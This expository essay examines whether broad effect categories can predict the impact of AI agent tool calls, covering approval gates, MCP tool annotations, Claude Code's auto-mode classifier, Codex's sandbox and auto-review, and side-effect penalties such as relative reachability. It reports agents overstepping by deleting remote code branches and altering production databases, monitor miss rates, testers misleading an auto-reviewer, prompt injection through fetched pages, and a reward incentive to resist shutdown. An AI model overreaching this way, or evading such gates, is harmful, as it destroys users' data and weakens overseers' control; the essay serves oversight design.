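# Can the impact of an action be judged from a coarse category of effect?

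## What a category of effect is asked to predict

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools. It may run commands, edit files, search the web or send messages to people. This is close to the definition in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use agents built on the company's Claude models. People who run agents need to tell which actions could do serious damage, and they commonly go by an effect category, which is a broad label for what a kind of action does, such as read, write, delete or send. An action's impact is how much it changes what is true or what can become true. Actions with the same label can differ in impact, and how much they differ determines whether the label is enough to supervise an agent.

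### Agents, tool calls and gates

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the user's request and the results so far, then proposes a tool call, which is a single request to run a command or use a program, with its arguments (such as a file name, an address, or the text of a message). Software around the model executes the call and returns the result, and the model proposes the next call. Fixing one bug can take dozens of these rounds.

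Some calls go wrong although nobody intends harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of the company's coding agent, mentions incidents from an internal log. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a remote server. In another, it attempted changes to a production database, the live database that a running service depends on. Such errors can begin with a wrong assumption about the agent's environment, for example that a shared resource is a test copy.

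Developers therefore place a gate between the proposal and its execution, a check that allows the proposed call, blocks it or asks a person. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes one such arrangement, in which every proposed action goes to the gate first and the agent continues only after the gate has responded. Because the gate acts before the call runs, it can prevent damage, but it can't observe the call's effects. Comparing the system before and after the call would show what changed, but by then the table is gone or the email is in someone's inbox. Unless the call is first rehearsed on a copy of the system, the gate has to rely on a prediction.

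A good prediction usually needs information about the state of the environment, which is everything about the computer and its surroundings that affects what a call will do. This includes which files exist, whether there is a backup, which database a connection leads to, and who is on a mailing list. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) defines a task in which a gate receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the candidate action. An action counts as unsafe if it would cause a consequential side effect in that state.

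A gate that works purely by category does not use the state. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contains a typical rule of this kind, under which deleting files and sending emails always warrant approval, while reading files and searching the web generally do not. Such rules are appealing because an engineer can assign the labels once, a user can understand them, and looking one up takes almost no time.

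### Types of action and particular actions

Philosophers call "delete a file" a type of action, and deleting this file, on this machine, at this moment, a token of that type. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, traces the distinction to C. S. Peirce, who observed that the word "the" may appear twenty times on a printed page, though English has only one such word. A token, for Peirce, is a single thing or event with its own place and time. Only token deletions lose anyone's data. The type has consequences in a weaker sense, as a tendency or an average over many deletions in many circumstances.

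An action a has a category c(a), and its impact when it happens in state s is I(s,a). For now, impact can be read as the amount of change compared with not taking the action; how to turn it into a formula is a separate research question. Because the category doesn't depend on s, an action that has a small impact in one state and a large impact in another has the same category in both, and any prediction based only on the category will be wrong in at least one of them.

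Pairs of actions that share a type but differ in impact are easy to find. *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that act in physical surroundings, includes wiping a stove burner, which is safe or hazardous depending on the burner's temperature. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SABER* that resetting a database can be routine in development and catastrophic in production. For agents that operate a phone, the type of action can be as coarse as "click", and *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) notes that the safe and unsafe choices may be two clicks on the same screen that differ only in their target.

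A call doesn't always name its target. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same command deletes different things in two workspaces. A user asks an agent to clear out old build products and recompile the project, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. This command runs instructions stored in a separate file, the Makefile. In one workspace, those instructions delete a folder of build products, which the computer can regenerate. In the other, they delete the source code and its history. Someone who reads only the command can't tell which workspace it will run in.

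Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, ran a controlled test of this kind of contrast using 300 pairs of situations. The situations in each pair share the same task, earlier observations and tool call, but differ in a single fact that makes the call safe in one and unsafe in the other. In 75 of the pairs, that fact concerns a property or consequence of the action. In the rest, it concerns authorization, rules or consent, which bear more on whether the agent may act than on how much the action changes. Because the researchers built the pairs to differ, the test cannot show how often such contrasts arise in ordinary work. It does show that one fact about the state, absent from the call, can change whether the call is safe.

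The category c(a) is a good substitute for the impact I(s,a) when impact varies little among calls in the same category. If it varies a lot, the category gives an average that may describe hardly any of the actual calls.

### Five harmful deletions in a hundred

Suppose an agent proposes 100 delete calls in a month. Ninety-five would remove things nobody needs, and five would destroy something valuable. The gate decides using only the label "delete". If it allows the category, it lets through all five harmful calls (missed harms). If it blocks the category, it stops those five but also the 95 harmless calls (false blocks). If it asks a person every time, that person sees the five harmful calls but is also interrupted for the 95 harmless ones.

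Engineers usually report these errors as a missed-harm rate, the share of harmful actions that the gate allows, and a false-block rate, the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Anthropic measured both rates for a gate that reads the user's messages and the agent's calls. The gate missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, a small sample, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. A gate that allows every deletion has a missed-harm rate of 100% for deletions and a false-block rate of zero, and blocking every deletion reverses these rates.

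Which policy is best depends on what the errors cost. Let p be the probability that a call is harmful, L the loss if a harmful call goes through, and k the cost of interrupting someone. Allowing the call has an expected cost of p × L. Asking costs k, provided that the person always answers correctly. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

p × L > k.

With p at 5%, L has to exceed 20 times k. If an interruption takes a dollar's worth of a developer's time, the gate should prompt the developer before deletions when a harmful one costs more than $20 on average, and allow them all when it costs less.

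This is an ordinary application of expected cost, which Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) set out for classification in general. Recent work on agents adds to this comparison. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) lets an agent proceed only if the expected loss is no greater than the cost of abstaining. It also limits the probability of a large loss, since the average loss can be low even when a rare disaster is possible. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives k a more careful meaning by subtracting the demand on a user's attention from the reward for completing the task. The demand is weighted by how much reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of it.

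In Elkan's example of a bank deciding whether to approve credit card transactions, the loss that L stands for depends on the size of the purchase. The bank earns 2% on a legitimate purchase and loses the full amount on a fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate customer costs it $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudster is worth $20. If the chance of fraud is 5%, approving a $100 purchase costs the bank about $3 on average and refusing it costs $18, so the bank should approve. At the same chance of fraud, approving a $5,000 purchase costs $155 on average and refusing it still costs $18, so the bank should refuse, even though the purchase is 95% likely to be legitimate. A label such as "card purchase" or "delete" doesn't determine the probability or the loss in a particular case.

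The assumption that people answer correctly is also too generous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom met one approval request for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic published the result as a reason for moving its users to an automated gate. Still, the figure is low enough to matter. If reviewers catch a fraction r of the harmful calls, asking is worthwhile only when r × p × L > k. With r at 13.6% and p at 5%, the loss L has to exceed about 147 times k, the burden of an interruption, instead of 20 times.

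The fraction r also depends on how often the gate prompts the user. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 5%, the loss from a dangerous command has to exceed 400 times the loss from an interruption for asking to be worthwhile. The 95 needless prompts therefore waste time and also make users less likely to notice the five dangerous commands.

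A more complex rule does not help if the category is its only input. All 100 deletions have the same category, so the rule must treat them all the same way or choose among them at random. If it flags a random share q of them, it will flag, on average, 5q harmful calls and 95q harmless ones. That is the same share of each group, so the rule cannot separate harmful calls from harmless ones.

Wu and colleagues matched dangerous tasks with safe twins that have the same request and command but run harmless code. The safety model TS-Guard has much more information than a category of effect, because it reads the request and the session history. It still blocked the harmful command in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks, and it blocked 8.8% of the safe twins.

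Facts about the state make it possible to tell safe and unsafe situations apart. One measure that Chen and colleagues applied to their matched pairs is the rate at which a model outputs "block" in the unsafe situation minus the rate in the safe one. A category rule scores zero because it gives the same answer to both. Six language models that received the facts were far from perfect, but they scored between 49 and 95 percentage points on the pairs that differ in effect. In the example of the 100 deletions, where a loss costs $200, an interruption costs $1 and the reviewer always answers correctly, allowing everything costs $1,000 and reviewing everything costs $100. A gate that could identify the five harmful calls from the state would send only those to the reviewer, at a cost of $5.

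However, variation within a category is a problem only if some of its actions are worth asking about and others are not. If a company's agent could delete only production tables, the losses might range from thousands of dollars to millions, but it would be right to ask every time. Categories can also help predict risk. Suppose that 1 in 100 reads is harmful, compared with 5 in 100 deletions. If the loss from a harmful action is between 20 and 100 times the cost of an interruption, the sensible policy is to ask about deletions and allow reads, which requires knowing only the category. Even then, most of the uncertainty remains within the categories. If reads and deletions are equally common, the difference between them accounts for about 1.4% of the variance in harm (0.0004 out of 0.0291).

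### Six example calls

These percentages are invented, so they don't show how much real actions vary, or in what respects. Six calls that could plausibly occur in a working day make the question more concrete.

| Tool call | Effect category | What the category leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a scratch file | Delete | Whether anything still needs the file |
| Delete a production table | Delete | Whether a usable backup exists, and which services read the table |
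| Edit a file that has a saved copy | Write | Whether the saved copy is up to date |
| Send an email | Send | Who receives it and what it contains |
| Fetch a web page | Read | What the text of the page leads the agent to do next |
| Run a project's build script | No clear place | Nearly everything, since the effects are those of the script |

Two actions can both count as deletion but differ widely in severity. When Anthropic graded the severity of harm in recorded sessions from 0 to 10, overwriting a scratch file was an example of a 0 and deleting rows from a production database was an example of a 7. Someone can inspect and undo a file edit as long as the earlier version survives, which is why Anthropic lets its coding agent edit files inside a project without a separate check.

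Whether an email does harm can depend on what happened earlier in the session. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) describes an agent that collects internal customer feedback, extracts details that identify the customers, and then sends a summary to an outside address, a step that looks ordinary by itself.

Fetching a page seems to change nothing, and most schemes would count it as reading, but the page may contain text that an attacker wrote to redirect the agent. According to a 2026 post on the blog of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, what a tool's output brings back matters as much after the call as before it. The build script's name describes its purpose, but its effects depend on code that someone may have changed since yesterday.

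A category of effect might be expected to predict three properties of an action. Reversibility is whether someone can return the affected state to what it was, and with how much effort or expense. Scale is how much the action changes, such as how many records, machines or people it affects. Downstream consequence is what happens after the call returns, as when a customer receives an email with the wrong price and places an order because of it.

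## How agent guardrails sort actions by effect

Developers of agent software already sort actions by effect, but they define the categories differently. Some guardrails rely on labels supplied by each tool's maker. Others use a few fixed categories and have a second language model examine the uncertain cases.

### Four labels for any tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard provides a small vocabulary that many products share. In MCP, a program that offers tools is called a server, and the application that runs the agent is called a client. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four true-or-false annotations to each tool.

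| Annotation | What it tells the client | Value if omitted | What a client may do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | False | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| Destructive | Whether the tool's changes destroy something, as opposed to adding to it | True | Show a warning before the call |
| Idempotent | Whether the client can safely repeat the same call | False | Retry after a failure |
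| Open-world | Whether the tool deals with outside parties | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

The defaults are deliberately cautious. If a server omits the annotations, a client that follows the standard assumes the tool may destroy data, may do further damage when repeated, and may return text from strangers. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up old files. The agent picks a deletion tool, and the client lists the files in a dialog before any are deleted.

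These labels are only as reliable as the server that supplies them. A malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. When developers first discussed the labels, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered how a client could use one that it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the developers decided to treat every label as a hint. Clients must distrust these hints unless they trust the server, and each client decides how much weight to give them. In practice, most clients trust a server if the user installed it.

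If a server wrongly marks a tool as destructive, the user only sees an unnecessary warning, but if it wrongly marks a tool as read-only, the client may skip a warning that the user needed. A client can therefore act on a destructive label from an unknown server, but it shouldn't skip a check because of a read-only label.

Even an accurate annotation describes a tool rather than a particular call to it, so a deletion tool carries the same label whether the agent uses it to delete a scratch file or a customer database. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering changes. Its open questions include whether annotations should be able to vary from one call to the next, and whether a few well-defined hints are better than a richer vocabulary.

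### What 98,291 tools declare

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined how server authors use the four annotations. They took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and requested a tool list from every server with a remote address. Of 9,234 servers, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. The researchers did not call any of the tools, so they could not check whether the annotations were accurate.

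About 74% of tools have at least one annotation, and 62% have all four. One publisher raises both figures because it accounts for 45% of the tools and fills in every field. Among the remaining tools, only 30% have all four annotations, and 47% have none.

The destructive hint is the annotation that bears most directly on harm, but it provides very little information. Authors set it on 65.8% of tools, though most of these tools are also marked read-only, which makes the hint irrelevant. Only 12.9% of all tools have a destructive hint that applies, and only 3.1% have one that marks the tool as destructive. Leaving out the dominant publisher barely changes these two figures.

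A client that applied the cautious defaults strictly would have to treat the 26% of tools without any annotation as potentially destructive, about eight times the share that tool authors describe as destructive. Many of its warnings would come from a missing label rather than a known danger, and users would have no way to tell which.

Server authors distinguish among their own tools, but only coarsely. Among servers that offer several tools and use annotations, 77% have more than one combination of labels. But in the median server that uses annotations, the most common combination covers 79% of the tools.

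Trofimov and Novikov also compared the vocabulary with the information software would need to avoid eight kinds of failure. In one of them, an agent pays an invoice, receives no acknowledgment, and pays it again. The idempotent hint only partly helps, because it doesn't supply an identifier that would let the payment service detect the repeat. The annotations can't express the information needed to prevent any of the other seven failures. In particular, none of the four annotations indicates whether someone can cancel the action, refund a payment or restore what was changed, as a label for recovery would have to.

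### Where writing ends and destruction begins

MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. Sending an email is additive by that test, because it adds messages to mailboxes and removes nothing. A developer could therefore reasonably set an email tool's destructive hint to false, and any warning would then have to come from the open-world hint.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, draw the line by consequence. Their EffectWorld, released in October 2026, is a simulated environment for training and testing small language models, and every tool in it has one of four effect types:

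- A *pure* tool only computes something from its arguments, such as the date of next Friday.
- A *read* tool looks at the state without changing it.
- A *write* tool makes a change that someone can correct later, such as moving a calendar event.
- A *destructive* tool makes a change that nobody can take back, because it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money.

Sending an email is destructive in this scheme because the recipients have read it. Placing an order is also destructive, while putting an item in a shopping cart is a write. The label "destructive" therefore gives a gate more information about what matters to the user. It is also harder to assign, since whoever labels the tool has to judge what usually happens when it is used. Because the label is still assigned to the tool rather than to each use of it, an email to a colleague and an email to every customer fall into the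 same category.

Each effect type has a rule the agent must follow. Before a destructive call, for example, the agent must propose the action and wait for the user to confirm it. A program can replay an agent's calls against the labels to check whether it followed the rules, without a human judge or another language model. On 498 office tasks, the small open model Qwen3-4B made 94 destructive calls without confirmation. After training on examples that used the same office tools, it made none.

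They then tested whether the habit carried over to an online shop, whose 17 tools never appeared in training. The untrained model completed 74% of the shopping tasks, and two trained versions completed 79% and 83%. But these two versions also made more destructive calls without confirmation, 37 and 24, compared with the untrained model's 7 in 547 tasks. On tasks that involved buying an item, the trained models paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 cases.

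Kovalenko and Redchych attribute this to the models learning to confirm based on the names of particular tools, because the training examples didn't display the effect labels. When the researchers wrote the labels into the tool descriptions and renamed some of the tools, unconfirmed calls fell from 24 to 19, which is within the range of chance. The share of purchases that followed a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. Three other small models showed the same pattern, with unconfirmed calls in the shop rising from 1 to 45, 2 to 6 and 2 to 39 after training. One of the three rarely called any tool before training, so it had few opportunities to make this mistake.

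The agent's habit of following the rule transferred poorly to the shop, but the same checking program could still identify violations there because someone had labelled the shop's tools. A gate outside the model could likewise enforce "confirm before anything destructive" for any correctly labelled tool, even one the model had never seen. This is a good reason to build the categories into the gate rather than rely on the agent to remember them.

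### An explicit "maybe"

No fixed label is right for some types of action. A click, for example, can open a menu or place an order. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that allows for this uncertainty. The gate is part of a Microsoft research prototype, also called Magentic-UI, in which agents browse the web, run code and handle files under a user's supervision. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible.

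This scheme treats uploading a file as always irreversible, so the gate requires the user's approval. It treats scrolling down a page as never irreversible, so the scroll goes ahead immediately. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so the gate passes the proposed click to a language model, which decides whether the user needs to approve it.

This arrangement uses the language model only where an action's category doesn't reliably indicate its impact. The number of model calls it avoids depends on how many actions fall into the middle group, and for an agent that works in a browser, many of the important decisions are clicks.

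Developers also have to assign actions to the two outer categories correctly. If a developer wrongly marks an action as "never irreversible", neither the model nor the user checks it. The opposite mistake is less serious but can cause unnecessary approval requests. For instance, the gate will require approval to upload a draft to a private folder, even though the user can often delete the draft afterward.

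### Claude Code's auto mode

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a more elaborate version of this pattern for its coding agent, Claude Code. The feature, auto mode, replaces most approval requests with automated decisions. It originally sorted actions into three tiers.

Actions in the first tier always pass. They include the use of tools that cannot change anything, such as file readers and text search, and any actions the user has specifically allowed. The second tier consists of edits to files inside the project, which also pass because the user can review them with version control, which records successive versions of the code. Everything else falls into the third tier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. A second language model, the classifier, allows or blocks these actions.

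The classifier works in two stages. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. The classifier has to judge a command by what it would do, not how it is worded. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the contents of the script.

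At launch, the classifier had more than twenty default rules for blocking actions, in four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation, such as by overwriting the history of a code repository
- weakening security, such as by turning off logging
- trusting something without good reason, such as by running code from an outside repository
- bypassing review or affecting other people, such as by deploying software to production.

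Only the first group resembles an effect category like "delete" or "send". To apply the others, the classifier needs information about who owns a resource, what the user trusts and which safeguards are in place.

The rules have since become longer and more specific. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session began, and from clearing a shared temporary folder with a wildcard, a pattern that matches many files at once. But the agent may delete the exact jobs that it created earlier in the same session. A gate based only on the category "delete" would treat these three cases alike. Claude Code also no longer allows every read automatically. It asks the user the first time the agent tries to read a file outside its working folders. Anthropic has also added some checks on the current state of the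 project.

Anthropic published error rates for the March version, both for the first stage alone and for the two stages together.

| | Ordinary calls blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The ordinary calls came from Anthropic's employees. In the overreaching actions, the agent went beyond what an employee wanted. The second stage reduces false blocks from about 850 to about 40, but it more than doubles the rate of missed harms. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were errors about whether the user had consented, not about how dangerous the action was.

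If 1 in 1,000 calls were harmful, the second stage would prevent about 81 false blocks per 1,000 calls but miss about 0.1 more harmful calls. It would therefore be worth having only if a missed harm were less than about 780 times as bad as a false block. A false block usually does little damage in auto mode, since the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. This supports Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

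### Codex and the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, sorts actions mainly by how far they can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control. The first is a sandbox enforced by the operating system. By default, it lets the agent's commands change files only in the current workspace and blocks network access. The second is an approval policy, which determines when Codex has to ask before going beyond those limits.

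OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, lists "Ask for approval" as the mode to start with for most tasks, so the user is still the default reviewer there. In the desktop app, users have to enable the other modes in the settings before they can select them. Claude Code, by contrast, now starts interactive terminal sessions in auto mode.

Codex also uses MCP annotations. It always requires approval for tools annotated as destructive, even if they are also marked read-only. Giving the destructive label precedence is sensible because labels may be false.

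Instead of asking the user to approve an action, Codex can send the request to a separate AI agent, a feature called Auto-review. The triggers OpenAI lists include edits outside the permitted folders, visits to new websites, and calls to tools whose annotations require approval. The reviewer rates each request's risk. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy allows them, while high-risk actions also need sufficient authorization from the user. Codex refuses critical-risk actions.

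*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the division of labour with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer examined the other 720 and refused 7. In separate tests with artificial cases, it refused 90.3% of the actions in which an agent overreached.

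A sandbox limits how far damage can spread, without having to predict any command's effect, but it offers less protection inside its boundary. In Wu and colleagues' example, a build command deletes a project's source code and its history. Codex would run this command without review because the workspace is open to changes. The sandbox would protect the history, because Codex makes its folder read-only, but the user would lose any work not yet saved to the history.

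### Rules that match text and classifiers that read context

Some of these gates apply purely syntactic rules, which compare the text of a call with a pattern. For example, a user might allow the exact command `npm test` or forbid every command that begins with `git push`. The same call always gets the same result, and anyone can predict that result by reading the rule.

Syntactic rules are weak because commands with similar text can have very different effects. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` permits anything a Python program can do, including deleting files and sending data. Such rules are common, probably because users get tired of approving commands one by one. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created such rules, and another 5% had allowed all shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable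 minority" of users within OpenAI allowed all commands beginning with `python`. Claude Code suspends these broad rules during auto mode because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

A classifier that also reads the context can treat identical commands differently. A syntactic rule can only always allow or always block `rm -rf "$VAR"`, which deletes whatever folder the variable VAR refers to. In auto mode, the classifier looks for an earlier step that set the variable. If it can't find one, it blocks the command until the user names the folder or the agent writes out the full path.

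This flexibility makes the answer less certain. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused. Auto mode has a related weakness. If a user tells Claude Code not to push any changes, the classifier will normally block pushes. But it relies on finding that instruction in the conversation each time, and condensing a long conversation sometimes removes it. Anthropic therefore advises users who want a guarantee to write a deny rule, which is syntactic. Deny rules apply even in the mode that skips nearly all other checks.

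### The case for coarse categories

Coarse categories take less work to create and less computation to use than a more discerning gate. In EffectWorld, a developer declares a tool's effect type, a yes-or-no flag for repeated calls, and a pattern for the resources the tool reads and writes. A classifier, by contrast, has to process part of the conversation before each action it reviews.

Categories are also easy to inspect. Before an agent goes into service, a security team can read the list of labels and work out what the gate will do with every tool. If a language model makes these decisions instead, the team can only estimate what it will do by testing it on examples. A fixed label also does not depend on the conversation, so neither a persuasive agent nor a malicious web page can change it. A wrong label is wrong in the same way each time, which makes the error easier to find and correct.

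The alternative, having a person judge each case, works badly. In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weaker evidence. It does not prove that they are careless, because most commands are harmless, and OpenAI's automated reviewer also approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

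The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline in long sessions, whereas the testers' did. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. If the testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, and behaved as they did in the study, the combined block rate would have been 89.6%, almost the same as the classifier's alone.

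This comparison comes from the company that sells the classifier, and the testers were not working on their own projects. They also knew they were in an evaluation, though not what it was measuring.

Other, weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 coding agent users. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking at it closely.

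People may be better at judging larger units of work. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that they read plans before answering.

The weakness of human review is a strong reason to automate the approval of actions. It supports coarse categories less directly, because Anthropic compared people with a classifier that reads context, not with a fixed list of labels. It is also a reason not to use a category to decide when to ask a person, since frequent prompts make reviewers less attentive.

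A category is therefore most useful when the gate can allow or block every action in it without asking anyone. For example, text search inside a project can always go ahead. Auto mode refuses to send secrets to an outside address even if the user requests it, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Most deletions, messages and shell commands are less clear-cut, and the gate needs more information than their category to decide whether to allow them.

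## Relative reachability: impact as lost options

Before a gate can predict an action's impact, someone has to define impact. Much of the work on exact definitions comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The designer writes a reward for the task and may leave out everything else that matters. If a robot is rewarded only for crossing a room quickly and a vase is in the shortest path, the robot will walk into the vase. Breaking the vase is a side effect, a change that is neither the goal of the task nor needed to achieve it. Breaking eggs to make an omelette is also permanent, but it isn't a side effect because the task requires it.

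A designer could ban damage to vases, then to lamps, and so on, but would never finish the list. Banning every irreversible change would be simpler, but it would also rule out the omelette, however much someone wanted it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty instead of a ban. At every step, the agent receives

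task reward − β × d(s, b).

Here s is the state the agent has reached, and b is the baseline state it is compared with. The deviation measure d is a number for the difference between them, and the weight β determines how much that number counts against the task. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the time the robot saves by walking through the vase, but not the reward for a finished omelette.

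The designer therefore has to decide what to compare the result with and how to measure the difference. Krakovna and her co-authors, all at the AI company DeepMind, showed that a poor choice of either can make an agent behave badly. Their proposal still influences work on agents. Kovalenko and Redchych cite it as earlier work on avoiding side effects, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility, which generalises the proposal by considering goals instead of states.

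### Choosing a baseline

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) had already written an AI's objective as a task score minus a weighted penalty for impact. Their baseline was a world in which the AI is never switched on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagined sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The penalty compares what the world would probably be like if the signal arrived and if it didn't. One version compares a huge list of broad facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Krakovna and colleagues turned this general idea into measures that a program can compute in a small simulated world.

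The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, which works well as long as only the agent changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated sushi restaurant to show what happens when something else causes changes too. A conveyor belt moves a dish one square after each of the agent's actions, and a customer eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent's only task is to walk to a goal square. Once the customer has eaten, the agent can never return to a state in which the dish is intact, so a penalty based on the starting state may count the meal against the agent. The agent can keep more states reachable by taking the dish off the belt.

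This behaviour is called interference. A software agent on a busy server could have the same incentive. If customers placed orders while the agent worked, a comparison with that morning's database would attribute the orders to the agent, and the agent could lower its penalty by blocking them. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later gave an exact test for interference. The test removes the task reward, leaving only the impact term. If the agent can then do better than by following the default course of action, such as doing nothing, the impact term gives it an incentive to interfere.

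The inaction baseline solves the sushi problem. It is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the meal doesn't add to the penalty.

But the inaction baseline can create a different problem. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Once the agent does so, the actual world differs from the baseline, in which the vase breaks, and the agent may receive a small penalty at every step for as long as the vase survives. It can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

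Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which removes this incentive. The baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. This baseline is also the closest to the comparison a gate needs, between what would happen with the call and without it.

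On its own, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. When the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at the latest step, so the baseline also includes the broken vase and the agent receives no penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore add inaction rollouts, which are simulated futures in which the agent does nothing further. After each action, a simulator runs one future from the actual state and another from the baseline state. The vase breaks in the future where the agent put it on the belt and survives in the other. This difference adds to the penalty for putting the vase there.

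A rollout can also exaggerate harm. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent that jumps but, in the rollout, can't prepare for its landing. Similarly, if a software agent stops a server to restart it, the rollout would show the server staying down.

### When undoing an action is right

Krakovna and colleagues at first saw it as an advantage that the stepwise baseline removes all offsetting. By 2020 they had changed their minds, because some offsetting is useful. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The inaction rollout includes the broken vase, so the agent receives a penalty for opening the door, but the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once the door is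 open, it is part of the baseline, and the agent has no incentive to close it. A coding agent that opens a network port to run a test and should close it afterwards is in a similar position.

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues recommends going back to inaction from the start as the baseline, so that the agent compares its results with a world in which the door stayed closed. The paper relies on the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting. An agent that earns a reward for every moment the vase is intact, and not just once for the rescue, has a reason to leave the vase off the belt.

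Lindner and colleagues see three problems with this. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other side effects. Many tasks have no distinct state in which they are complete. And an agent that keeps earning a reward after finishing has a reason to resist being shut down. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna also said that it is hard to separate side effects from the effects that make a task worthwhile. A cure for cancer changes the world mainly through the people who live longer because of it, and no designer can list all those changes in a reward.

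### From unreachability to relative reachability

The remaining choice is the deviation measure. Krakovna and colleagues start with reachability, which expresses how easily the agent can get from one state to another:

R(x, y) = the maximum, over all policies, of E[γ^N].

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and E is the expected value. The discount factor γ makes distant states count for less. If γ is 0.99, for example, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, distance doesn't matter, and R is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach y.

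Unreachability measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline:

d_UR(s, b) = 1 − R(s, b).

If γ is 1 and chance plays no part, the penalty is 0 when the agent can return to the baseline and 1 when it can't, which makes it equivalent to a yes-or-no label, "irreversible". The penalty is 1 after the agent breaks one vase for good, and still 1 after it breaks a hundred. A gate that checks only whether a call is irreversible likewise gives the same result for losing one record as for losing a whole database. The 2020 paper makes the same point with an egg and a kitchen fire.

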